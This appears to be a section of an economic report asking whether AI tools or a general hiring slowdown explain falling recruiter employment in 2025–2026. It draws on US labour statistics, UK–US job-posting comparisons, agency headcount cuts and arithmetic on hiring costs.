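Recruiters' work depends on how many people a company hires, which can change much faster than its headcount. A company with 1,000 employees that loses 20 percent of them a year and grows by 5 percent has to hire 250 people. If only 12 percent leave and it stops growing, it has to hire 120. At 40 hires a year per recruiter, it needs about six recruiters in the first case and three in the second, even without any new technology. If the company bought AI tools in the same year, observers could easily mistake them for the reason the team halved.

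Cheaper recruiting does little to make up for such a fall, because finding workers costs much less than paying them. *More, but Worse* cites research that puts the cost of hiring a skilled worker at 10 to 17 weeks of wages. If hiring costs 13 weeks' wages and the worker stays three years, the employer spends 169 weeks' wages on hiring and pay combined. Halving the hiring cost reduces that to 162.5, a saving of about 4 percent.

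Even if companies hired 4 percent more people in response, recruiting work would fall to about 52 percent of its previous level, assuming the work per hire fell as much as the cost per hire. This implies a price elasticity of demand for recruiting of about 0.06, far below the 1 needed to keep employment steady. Cheaper recruiting matters more where people leave quickly, as in call centres, because employers pay the hiring cost more often. But if AI interviews also improve retention there, employers will have fewer people to replace.

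### Recruiter jobs in 2025 and 2026

Official American figures show a small decline after a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts recruiters among human resources specialists, who held 939,700 jobs in 2025. ERE's *What's Happening to Talent Acquisition Careers?* (2026), a trade publication's analysis of the Bureau's data, finds that employment in this group fell by 0.5 percent, or 5,030 jobs, in 2025, the first fall since the series began in 2012. That is less than 3 percent of the 187,550 jobs the group gained between 2020 and 2022. Median pay rose by almost 1.8 percent after inflation.

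These figures are hard to reconcile with a large, widespread replacement of recruiters by AI. Pin (2026), which sells recruiting software, reports that AI saves recruiters a full working day each week. If every company used that saving to cut staff, one in five recruiters would lose their job. But the employment category also includes people who handle benefits, training and employee relations, so the number of recruiters could have fallen more than the figures show. ERE concludes that the effect of the pandemic boom ending cannot yet be separated in the data from a lasting effect of AI.

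Comparing Britain with the United States gives a better idea of the cause. According to Gulf Times, by spring 2026 recruiter postings on Indeed had been falling for at least a year in Britain but rising since December in the United States. Employers in both countries could buy AI tools, but British employers faced higher payroll taxes and reported the steepest decline in hiring intentions among 42 countries. Pin cites official figures showing that American job openings hit a low of 6.5 million that same December and recovered to 7.1 million by August. Recruiter postings therefore moved with hiring in both countries, though AI could still have reduced the number of recruiters needed per vacancy.

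Other research points to a general hiring slowdown. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, found little sign that AI had caused a separate decline in American postings. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites LinkedIn data showing global hiring nearly 20 percent below its pre-pandemic level, mainly because of economic uncertainty and monetary policy. If recruiting work is proportional to hiring, this drop alone would reduce recruiting work by about a fifth. Recruiters seem to agree about the cause. In Top Echelon's *2026 State of the Recruiting Industry Report* (2026), a vendor's survey, 62 percent named the economy and job market as the main threat to their industry, and 14.6 percent named AI.

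The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of human resources specialists to grow 6 percent by 2035, twice the rate for all occupations. But the Bureau assumes in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology will advance at its historical pace, so the forecast is of little help in judging what much faster progress in AI would do to recruiters.

### Agencies, in-house teams and full-cycle roles

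AI might let companies run searches they used to pay agencies for. StaffingHub describes clients building up their own hiring teams, and *Recruiters chase specialised AI roles as their own jobs come under threat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that staffing firms are moving towards hard-to-fill roles. Both accounts are consistent with companies filling the easier jobs themselves, but neither measures how much work has moved in-house.

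Large agencies have shrunk. Gulf Times reports that Hays cut its consultants by 14 percent in about a year and that Robert Walters cut its headcount by 15 percent. It links the British agencies' troubles to weak hiring, which would reduce their work even if no client brought any in-house. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects specialist firms to grow faster than in-house departments as more companies contract the work out. Bain & Company's *Global Job Market Trends* reports that job postings in staffing and recruiting fell 5 percent in the year to June 2026, the smallest fall of any industry. Some of those postings may be for jobs at the agencies' clients, so they are only a rough guide to demand for recruiters.

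The evidence that full-cycle recruiters are replacing sourcers and coordinators is only anecdotal. Andrew Ng uses the role as an example without giving figures, and the trade press describes changes in recruiters' work without counting merged jobs. OpenAI's high task crossover figure for human resources staff doesn't show whether these jobs are merging, because sourcing, scheduling and recruiting all belong to that field. Official statistics can also miss the change, because a sourcer who becomes a full-cycle recruiter stays in the same category, and the loss of a coordinator's job may appear among human resources assistants.
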